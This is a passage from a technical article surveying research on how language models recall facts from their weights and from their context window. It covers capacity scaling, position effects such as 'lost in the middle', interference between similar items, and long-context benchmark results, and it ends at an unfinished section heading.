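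These models were small and learned little besides biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested real models on 1,400 questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. A tenfold increase in capacity produces fewer than ten times as many correct answers because the additional facts are increasingly obscure. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning.

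Li also examined mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total number of weights predicted factual accuracy better than the number used per token. This fits a result from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their weights per token but lost only about a quarter of their capacity.

### One reading or many exposures

A model stores the list's keys and values in the cache after reading it once, and later text doesn't change them. Writing to the weights takes much longer. The models trained by Allen-Zhu and Li stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100. An exposure here is any statement of the fact, usually in new words, so one pass through a large collection of text can provide many exposures to a common fact.

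Other text in the training data can make those exposures less effective. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the models learned which text was worth storing.

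Models don't learn facts after a fixed number of exposures, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures accuracy as a function of how often a fact appeared in training. The figure of 1,000 exposures is for models filled close to capacity, and a large model can learn a single fact much faster. Models probably also learn predictable text faster than a random word list. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented but plausible documents and tested whether they could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each. The models learned the documents quickly, though even the strongest needed more than a few passes to memorise every ending.

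New facts can also interfere with old ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, one after another, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled. When training repeated each fact in the same two formats, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when the prompt contained the fact, although those answers were marked more leniently.

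How well a model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. After ten later facts taught with varied examples, accuracy on an earlier one was 44% to 48%, compared with 8% to 9% after ten taught by repetition. How they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the increase in the log-probability of the original statement. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the model failing to access information it still stored.

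In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) stored facts in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they trained while leaving the original model unchanged. With a fixed amount of training, recall was 1.00 for up to 20 facts, 0.88 for 60 and 0.39 for 150. They caution that the test can't show whether recall fell because of too little training, interference between facts, or a limit on the adapter's capacity.

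The adapter recalled about 53 of the 60 facts and only slightly more, about 58, of the 150, but it probably had not reached its capacity. An adapter of this type has about 9.6 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold about 19 million bits, while 150 facts of 100 bits each need only 15,000. In a separate experiment with different training, similar adapters trained on 140 facts answered about 98% of recall questions. If the total amount of training is fixed, each of 150 facts also gets less than a seventh of the training that each of 20 would get.

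When each fact had its own small set of weights, recall was 1.00 with both 60 and 150 facts. Each set took about 220 KiB, which is more than the cache for one token in the small Llama 3. Like a cache, the total storage grows with every item.

Reading facts from the prompt takes less computation than training them into the weights, but the model must reread them in each new session unless the system saves the cache. With 140 facts in the prompt, Siavoshian and colleagues needed 2,442 tokens per question and 0.36 seconds of processing before the answer began. With the facts in an adapter, they needed 6 tokens and 0.04 seconds. These figures exclude the time spent training the adapter, so which option takes less computation overall depends on how often people use the facts before those facts need updating.

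### Longer training contexts can leave less in the weights

A training text may state that Budapest is the capital of Hungary and name the capital again some pages later. If both passages fit in the training context, the model can predict the second "Budapest" by copying the first. Its error is then small, so training only slightly changes the weights that would otherwise have to supply the name.

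Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested whether training a model on longer contexts makes it worse at tasks without them. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions, which come with no supporting text, peaked at a training context of around 2,048 tokens and then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at around 8,192 tokens.

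Their theoretical argument treats context and weights as alternative sources of the same information. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must contain to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ with a context of $k$ tokens. For any longer context of $m$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra tokens. The inequality shows that a model with more context can manage with less in its weights, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

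The researchers got more direct evidence by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents in the context. When more of those documents came from the question's field, the models later did better with helpful documents but worse with none, and misleading documents harmed their performance more. Since the number of documents stayed the same, the relevance of the context mattered as well as its length. In smaller models, training only the feed-forward layers gave better results without documents, while training only the attention layers gave better results with helpful ones.

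The closed-book scores from the first experiment are harder to interpret. The tests included everyday reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and part of the decline may come from a mismatch between long training texts and short questions. A control experiment suggests that the mismatch isn't the whole explanation. When Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the training sequences equally long but removed the connections between distant passages, both the initial gain and the later decline disappeared. It is unknown whether the best sequence length stays near 2,048 tokens in models with more than 750 million weights or with far more training data.

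## Does it matter where in the context an item stands?

The accuracy of 2023 language models depended heavily on where the relevant information was in the context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two tasks, and researchers now call the effect by the paper's title.

For the first task, the researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models each question along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. They then varied the position of the passage with the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 passages and with none.

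| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped curve. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when the answer moved from first to tenth place, leaving it slightly less accurate than when it had no passages and relied on its weights. The other curves are flatter. Claude-1.3's best and worst scores differ by only 4.2 points, and LongChat did well only when the answer came at the start.

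Models could answer many of these questions from their weights, so the first task mixes the two kinds of recall. The second task avoids this by using random identifiers. The model reads 75, 140 or 300 pairs of them, then has to give the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window scored 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs. When the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model got every pair right. In the original order, the model processes all the pairs before the requested identifier appears. Putting the question both before and after the passages made little difference in the first task.

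People who study a list and then recall it in any order also do best on the first items (the primacy effect) and the last ones (the recency effect). Liu and colleagues noted the resemblance and called it perhaps surprising, because attention can in principle read any earlier position equally well. The model still has a key and a value for every word, whereas a person in such an experiment no longer has the list.

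### Newer models

For simple questions, the effect of position has largely disappeared. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the script of the television series *Friends*. McKinnon spread 20 invented snippets evenly through the script, such as Monica saying that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender, and asked 26 questions about them. With reasoning switched off, the model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven context lengths, the longest filling 92% of its limit of about a million tokens. McKinnon also asked the questions without the snippets, to check that the model couldn't find the answers elsewhere in the script or in its weights.

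This result rules out a drop as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but not a small one. A model that failed one question in ten would still get all 26 right about 6% of the time. Perfect scores at seven lengths make such a failure rate unlikely, but each test used the same questions, and only about a third of the snippets were in the middle third of the text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

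| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These gaps are far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. The test was easier, because the other 19 passages were random rather than chosen to resemble the question. But that can't explain the whole improvement, because the older models still did worse on middle positions when Liu and colleagues used random passages.

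The smallest gaps may be noise. With 500 questions and an accuracy of around 70%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best and worst of five independent scores would differ by nearly 5 points by chance. The five scores here used the same questions at each position, so they are not independent, and chance should produce a smaller gap. Even so, a gap of 2 points in one model is weak evidence of an effect. The faint U-shaped curve found in most of the models is better evidence, because chance would not produce it repeatedly.

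Letting a model reason before answering flattened the curve further. On 65 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two-thirds of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages or to pick out the most relevant one. Reasoning seems to have helped the model more with judging the passages than with finding them.

### Where position still matters

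Position still makes a large difference, at least in a small model, when the question and the needed information have few words in common. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa, the meaning-based needle tests that Gema and colleagues also used. The model's average score was 28.5% with texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Reordering the text raised the score to 39.9%. Keeping the original order and adjusting the model's position encoding according to the question raised it to 46.1%. Both changes added less than a point on a question-answering task where the model already scored 79.6%.

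Position also matters when several items conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measures how much each piece of conflicting evidence contributes. Earlier evidence contributed more in all seven models tested, which ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The measurements come from a single dataset, but they show that a model can find every item and still rely more on some because of their position.

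In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval among competing sequences of meaningless tokens. Each prompt contained five short sequences, separated by about 200 random tokens. Each sequence had a unique cue, a token shared by all five, and a unique target. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the shared token, and the researchers recorded the probability of each target, averaged over 500 random arrangements. Most of the transformers gave the correct target the highest probability wherever it stood, but that probability varied with position. The paper's abstract describes retrieval as weakest in the middle, while its detailed results mostly describe a rise towards the end. The probabilities of the other four targets often rose slightly too, so the shared token caused some interference.

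### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main causes of the U-shaped curve, which lead to different expectations about whether training can remove it.

| Proposed cause | Can training remove the effect? |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the use of both early and recent information | Yes, if training rewards all positions in a suitable way |
| The network's structure favours both ends before any training | Training can compensate for the bias, but has to work against it |
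| Attention heads concentrate on the first tokens | Only if the model can recall the rest of the text without this habit |
| Position encodings weaken distant matches | Possibly, but changing the encoding should also work without training |

**Training demands.** Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-weight Llama from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free-recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In the running-span task, it had to output only the last $n$ items, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 7. It therefore had to output the last item every time, but the seventh from the end only one time in seven, when $n$ was 7.

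Models trained on free recall remembered nearly all the items, usually starting from the beginning of the list. Models trained on running span favoured the end of the list. When training combined the two tasks, both GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped recall curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but sometimes started from the beginning and sometimes from the end.

The experiment shows that a mixture of demands is enough to produce the curve in models never trained on ordinary text, but not that ordinary text contains the same mixture. Something else must also contribute to the preference for the start, since free recall rewards every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues found the same preference in a recurrent network, which reads from left to right, but not in T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions. They therefore attribute the preference partly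 to left-to-right processing.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows mathematically that causal masking and residual connections favour the beginning and end of a text before training begins. Causal masking prevents a position from attending to later ones. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the old vector passes through unchanged.

Three tokens and two layers are enough to see why. In an untrained model, each position attends about equally to every position it can see. Let the tokens be "patience", "notion" and "movie". After one layer without residual connections, the second position holds half "patience" and half "notion", and the third holds a third of each word. In the next layer, the third position averages all three vectors, so the words' shares in its final vector are:

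$$\text{patience: } \tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}, \qquad \text{notion: } \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{5}{18}, \qquad \text{movie: } \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{2}{18}$$

"Patience" has the largest share because the vectors at the other two positions also contain some of it. If each layer instead keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, the shares become 32% for "patience", 24% for "notion" and 44% for "movie", so the middle word has the least influence.

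For long texts and $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at position $x$, measured as a fraction of the text, is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

With three layers, this gives 10.6 for a token 1% of the way through and 0.24 for one halfway through. Residual connections add a spike at the very end.

Chowdhury found the predicted shape in an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers. Training deepened the valley, as the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 in the untrained model and about 1,000 in a trained copy. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how strongly each layer of ten trained models relies on attention rather than on its residual connection, and used these measurements to predict the models' influence profiles closely. When they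 strengthened or weakened the attention part, the balance between early and recent tokens shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Influence here means how much the output changes when the input at a position changes slightly, not whether the model can retrieve what stands there. An untrained transformer has a U-shaped influence profile, yet it can't repeat a word list from any position. Gemini 2.5 Flash presumably has causal masking and residual connections too, yet it found facts in the middle of a very long script. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the bias, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work. The theory does suggest that models learn more slowly to use the middle, because a weaker training signal reaches those positions.

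Basic design alone doesn't explain the differences between models either. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 2 with the same basic design. The version with 7 billion weights was more accurate only when the item stood near the end of the context, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate when it stood near either end.

**Attention to the first tokens.** Many attention heads attend mostly to the first token or two, called attention sinks, even if these carry little meaning. To test whether sinks matter, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where they were strongest. Free recall declined across the whole list, most of all at the start, and the GPT-2 models trained on the combined task lost their U-shaped curve. Running span hardly changed. Sinks therefore seem to support recall of the whole list as well as the advantage of its first items, so removing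 them is a poor way to correct that advantage. But because the intervention affected entire layers, some of the harm may come from disrupting heads unrelated to sinks.

Attention can't be the only cause. Bajaj and colleagues also tested state-space models, which carry information forward in a state of fixed size. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads, still showed a bias toward material near the beginning. The recurrent network was also biased toward the start. These results suggest that left-to-right processing can produce a primacy effect in several ways.

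Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. If this weakens distant matches, it could explain the advantage of recent text. But the U-shaped influence profile doesn't require rotary encoding, since Chowdhury's untrained model had practically the same profile with it switched off.

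Exact retrieval also seems to tolerate large changes in encoded position. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B read single needles correctly after 25 different changes to the positions stored in its cache, including one that gave every distant key the same position. The only placement that failed was distance zero, the current token's own position. However, matches weakened as distance grew beyond the range seen in training.

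The improvement on NoLiMa shows that encodings can still matter. Literal matches may be strong enough to work even in an unfavourable position, unlike weaker matches based on meaning. This would also explain why the effect disappeared first from simple factual questions. This is conjecture, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

The four causes are compatible, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes in a large commercial model. The structural bias exists before training, so training can't have caused it. But the Llama trained on 64-noun lists had near-perfect recall, as did Gemini on a long script, which shows that training can make accuracy almost independent of position even if some positions still have more influence than others. McKinnon suggests that better encodings and more training on needle tests explain Gemini's result, but did not test either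 explanation.

Liu and colleagues' results for Flan-UL2, whose encoder reads in both directions, suggest that the length of the training texts also matters. The model's accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions on texts within its training length, but it followed a U-shaped curve on longer ones. The decline in accuracy as total length grows is a separate effect, and a test that only adds text may not distinguish it from the effect of position.

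### Position in the context and position in the list

In the tasks with passages and pairs, the list fills nearly the whole context, so an item's position in the list is also its position in the context. Putting a short list inside a long document separates these two positions. If ten nouns are in the middle of a 100,000-token context, all ten are about equally far from both ends. A model that recalls the middle of a context poorly should have trouble with all of them, whereas one that recalls the ends of a list better should do better on the first and last nouns wherever the list is.

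Some evidence suggests that position matters within short stretches too. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each word in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word. In four models, the most recent words contributed most, and shuffling the words barely changed the pattern. With 50 words, the middle contributed noticeably less than the ends. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents and found that influence in a trained model spiked at the boundaries. Chowdhury interprets this as a smaller U-shape within each excerpt, so a clearly marked list might have its own U-shape. Both studies measured influence rather than recall.

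Multiple-choice questions are a behavioural example, since the four options stand close together. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct option was always B than when it was always A. For GPT-5.2, the largest gap between any two options was 2.2 points. However, the small model may have favoured the letter A rather than the first position, and we can't tell which from an experiment that moves the answer but not the letters.

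The small Pythia models showed the opposite of a primacy effect on repeated noun lists, probably because the first noun lacked a distinctive cue. A test of list position therefore has to give every item an equally good cue. It should also rotate the words, as Armeni, Honey and Linzen did.

### Retrieving items and retrieving their order

A model that has read "patience, notion, movie" and outputs "movie, patience, notion" has recalled every item, but none is in its original place. A free-recall test gives it full marks, while a strict test of serial recall gives it none. Researchers can score the order separately by looking at the steps between recalled items. The step from "movie" to "patience" goes back two places in the original list, a lag of −2, and the step from "patience" to "notion" has a lag of +1. The conditional response probability for a lag is the number of steps with that lag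 divided by the number of times such a step was possible:

$$\mathrm{CRP}(t) = \frac{\text{steps with lag } t}{\text{opportunities for a step with lag } t}$$

An opportunity exists only if the list has an item at that lag and the model has not already recalled it. In the output above, the model had one opportunity for a lag of +1, after "patience", and made that transition, so CRP(+1) is 1 even though every word is in the wrong place.

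The models that Salvatore and colleagues trained on free recall tended to follow each item with the next one in the list, even though training had rewarded shuffled outputs. In a separate task that required the right order, the model saw part of a list again and had to fill in the symbols that followed. Accuracy was close to its maximum when the tested parts came equally often from everywhere in the list, or mostly from near the end. When the researchers combined these two ways of choosing parts, accuracy again followed a U-shaped curve, strongly in the GPT-2 models and slightly in the Llama.

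The U-shape can therefore appear whether or not order matters, but the two tasks may rely on different mechanisms. Disrupting attention sinks reduced performance less when the model continued a sequence than when it freely recalled a whole list, possibly because the repeated symbols cue induction heads, while free recall begins without a cue. The continuation task also used single symbols instead of nouns, so the comparison is not exact.

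### Facts late in a training document

A fact's position in a training document also affects recall from the weights, which partly parallels these effects. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented biographies and on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, then asked questions without the documents. The models were much worse at recalling facts from later sentences. The table shows the percentage of exact answers about the films, with standard training and with some input tokens replaced by random ones during training.

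| Sentence containing the fact | 7 billion weights, standard | 7 billion, random replacements | 70 billion, standard | 70 billion, random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40.9 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 70.8 |
| 2nd | 6.3 | 26.9 | 27.2 | 48.8 |
| 3rd | 8.1 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 43.8 |
| 4th | 11.7 | 26.0 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| 5th | 11.6 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 38.0 |
| 6th or later | 10.7 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 36.0 |

These figures exaggerate the effect of position, because an article's first sentence usually contains simple facts, such as who made the film, and later sentences can be more complicated. To control for this, Saito and colleagues moved the original first sentence to later positions and trained a new model for each one. Accuracy on the same facts still fell when the sentence was in the middle or at the end. With random replacements, the 70-billion-weight model's accuracy fell by less than 2%.

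Unlike the curve for retention in context, this one has no clear recovery at the end, and it seems to have a different cause. The models could reproduce the documents almost perfectly when given the preceding text. A model always learns the fifth sentence after the first four, so it can come to depend on them as cues, but a question doesn't include them. When the researchers tested the moved sentence without its preceding text, models predicted it less well if they had seen it later in the document. Doubling the training time helped mainly with the first sentence. Random replacements make the preceding text a less reliable cue, which fits this explanation.

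The weights can therefore contain a late fact that the model fails to recall when asked, much like the stored but inaccessible facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark. With the relevant film article in context, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights answered 90.6% of the questions correctly by a more lenient measure, compared with 50.8% for the best fine-tuned model in the size comparison.

The experiment showed the models short documents in nearly fixed wording about 100 times. A common fact from pretraining may appear first in one document and last in another, so it has no single position even during training. The effect should matter more for facts that appear in only one of a model's training texts.

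A fact in the weights has no position when the model is asked about it. Training does not save the key, value or position number that the token "Budapest" had in any document. In "The capital of Hungary is", only the tokens of the question have positions, so there is no distance between "is" and the text from which the model learned the answer. The fact's position in a training document can matter only through its effect on the weights, for example if recall came to depend on the sentences before the fact. If the model first recites the document from memory, those sentences enter the context, where they have positions and supply the missing cues.

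## Does recall get worse as the list grows?

A list of 10,000 words differs from a list of ten in four ways that could affect recall:

- The context contains more tokens.
- The model has more items to keep apart.
- More of the items are likely to be similar or identical.
- A complete answer is much longer.

Lengthening a list changes all four at once, so we can't identify the cause from a falling score alone. Some experiments hold one or more of them constant, which helps to separate their effects.

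### More competitors for attention

In each attention head, the proportions add up to one, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose the key at the right position scores $s$ points higher than the keys at $n$ other positions, which all score the same. The right position then receives

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

of the head's attention. The table shows this share for a key that stands out clearly, with a lead of 10 points, and for one that has close rivals, with a lead of 2.

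| Other positions | Lead of 10 | Lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.95% | 42% |
| 300 | 98.7% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.0007% |

A longer list alone is fairly easy to overcome. If the number of competing items grows tenfold, the correct item's lead in attention score has to grow by only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to keep the same share of attention. Similar items are a bigger problem because they reduce the lead.

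The model can still answer correctly when the right position gets a small share of attention. With a lead of 2 and 300 competitors, the right position gets 2.4% and each of the others 0.33%, so the right word contributes about seven times as much as any other. A real model also has many heads, and later layers can strengthen a weak signal.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes interference to every entry in the key-value cache taking part in every attention calculation, with no mechanism for selectively suppressing any of them. No entry's share of attention ever reaches zero, but a low enough score makes it negligible, so a trained head can ignore nearly all of a text. The difficulty is giving low scores to items that closely resemble the right one.

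### Pairs in small models

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many entity-task pairs a model can keep apart. Each prompt lists $K$ entities, each with a one-token task, and then asks for the task of one entity chosen at random. An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right task higher than any other task in a fixed pool. Guessing at random from the pool would be correct 4% of the time.

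Some models make mistakes even with a single pair, so the researchers compared each model with its own score at that level. If $p(K)$ is the accuracy with $K$ pairs and $b$ is the chance level, the retained performance is

$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - b}{p(1) - b}$$

The half-recall load, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which $r(K)$ falls to one half. For a model that scores 96% with one pair, accuracy at $K_{50}$ is 50%, halfway between 96% and 4%.

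In 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, the half-recall load grew with the number of weights $N$ as

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

A model with ten times as many weights could therefore handle about 6.6 times as many pairs. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the exponent, 0.67 to 1.25, corresponds to 5 to 18 times as many pairs, and because the 11 models come from only four families.

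A coarser measure is the smallest tested number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the halfway point. It ranged from 3 to 24 across 29 models with up to 12 billion weights. Three models reached 24, the highest value possible because the test had only 24 entities.

All these models are small by current standards, and even among them, size isn't the only thing that matters. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion weights. Qwen2.5 went from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion weights to 24 at 3 billion, then down to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Extending the formula to a model hundreds of times larger would be unsafe.

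The formula also fails for very small models. For a transformer with 5 million weights, it predicts a capacity of 0.14 pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained models of this size directly on the task, and the models could learn about 3.7 pairs. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a pretrained model's capacity depends on what it was trained to do as well as on its size. In the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the training steps needed by four to six.

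GPT-2's results depend a lot on how recall is tested. With Mary's word lists, GPT-2 predicted repeated nouns about equally well in lists of three and ten. In the coarser test of pairs, larger versions of GPT-2 fell below halfway at 3 pairs, and in a second version of that test they couldn't reliably recall even one. When a word list is repeated, the preceding words are a cue for each noun, whereas the test of pairs puts a random entity in a new sentence, so continuing the earlier text helps less.

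Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested the effect of text length separately from the number of pairs by adding 256 tokens of unrelated filler before the question. With eight pairs, accuracy across eight models ranged from 27% to 96% without the filler and from 10% to 31% with it. Even with a single pair, the filler lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

Whether the filler reduced capacity depends on the baseline. The half-recall load fell by almost half when measured against each model's single-pair score without filler, but hardly changed when measured against its single-pair score with filler. The filler may have made every question harder, regardless of the number of pairs, rather than making long lists especially difficult. The effect of the number of pairs is harder to isolate than the effect of text length, because adding pairs also lengthens the text.

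### Earlier values of the same item

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested interference between items that share a cue. Their prompts repeatedly change the value of each of 46 categories. "Visual art", for example, might change from "Braque" to "Pollock" to "Basquiat" to "seascape", with updates to other categories in between. At the end, the model has to give the latest value of every category.

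Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 40 updates as between 40 and 400. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category. Telling models to ignore outdated values helped only slightly. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun increased the number of competing values but kept the input length constant, so longer text alone doesn't explain the decline.

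Accuracy declined differently when the updates came in strict sequence instead of being mixed at random. It stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. This threshold was higher for larger models of the same family.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of prompt but asked for either the first value or the latest one. Across 39 models, average accuracy on both questions was about 94% with three values per category. With 300 values, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Accuracy for the first value was still 96% with 50 values, then fell to 73% with 100.

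Every model did better overall on first values than on latest ones, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 named all the first values correctly even with 300 per category, yet it ranked 35th of 39 on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both. Model size explained 49% of the variation between models on first values and only 6% on latest values. Wang and Sun had found 26% for latest values, with a smaller set of models.

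Words that did not appear in the prompt made up less than 1% of errors on either question. When asked for the latest value, the models gave another value from the right category in 56% of errors and no value in 43%. They still had access to words from the prompt but couldn't reliably identify the most recent one.

Some of these scores may reflect more than memory. With 200 or more values, accuracy on latest values in a given session tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to competition in which one candidate gets all the attention. But each session asks about 46 categories, and a model could also fail nearly all of them by following the wrong rule, such as always giving an early value. Interference can't explain why one small Llama model scored 0% on first values with three per category and 76% with 300.

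This kind of interference also affects ordinary word lists if words occur more than once. In the list of 10,000 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 8,192, the chance that a given word appears nowhere else is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{8192}\right)^{9999} \approx 0.295$$

About 70% of the positions therefore hold a word that also appears elsewhere in the list. An induction head that matched only the previous word would often find several possible continuations. Matching the previous two words removes nearly all of this ambiguity, since the list contains on average fewer than one repeated two-word sequence. A model that can match several tokens at once can therefore recite a long random list much more easily.

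### The eight-needle test

The most widely reported test of recall among similar items in a long context is OpenAI's version of multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes the test. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts, such as poems, letters and riddles. Several of the requests are identical. In one example, the user repeatedly asks for a riddle about cars, and the final instruction is to reproduce the sixth riddle, preceded by a given random string.

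In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight identical requests. The model has to find the right one of the eight resulting texts and copy out only that one.

An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the answer matches the correct text, from 0 to 1. An answer that copies the wrong riddle can get some credit if the two riddles share passages, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that exactly 96% of the answers were correct.

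In September 2025, the best model that Mai and Attia tested scored only 0.256 on a sample of MRCR prompts, which require a model to tell several similar passages apart in up to about 128,000 words of text. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, although it correctly answered 88% of simple questions about a single passage at a similar length.

The eight-needle scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines figures collected in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) with those OpenAI published for its two later models. The OpenAI scores are for contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, and the others are for about 1 million.

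| Model | Release | Eight-needle score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% |

With contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.5% for GPT-5.4.

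Small differences in the table mean little because the developers and outside testers used different settings. For GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* lists scores of 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0% from three sources. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the best scores from any level of reasoning effort. Different settings can't explain a rise from 16% to 96%, but they could change the order of models with similar scores.

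GPT-5.4, a leading model in early 2026, scored 97.3% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 86.0% with 64,000 to 128,000, and 36.6% in the longest range. The number of identical requests stayed at eight, so the decline came from the additional conversation. This contained other requests and short texts, which are more distracting than random filler would be. GPT-6 Astra has almost eliminated the decline on this test.

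OpenAI's comparison has no eight-needle scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra's result is typical of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

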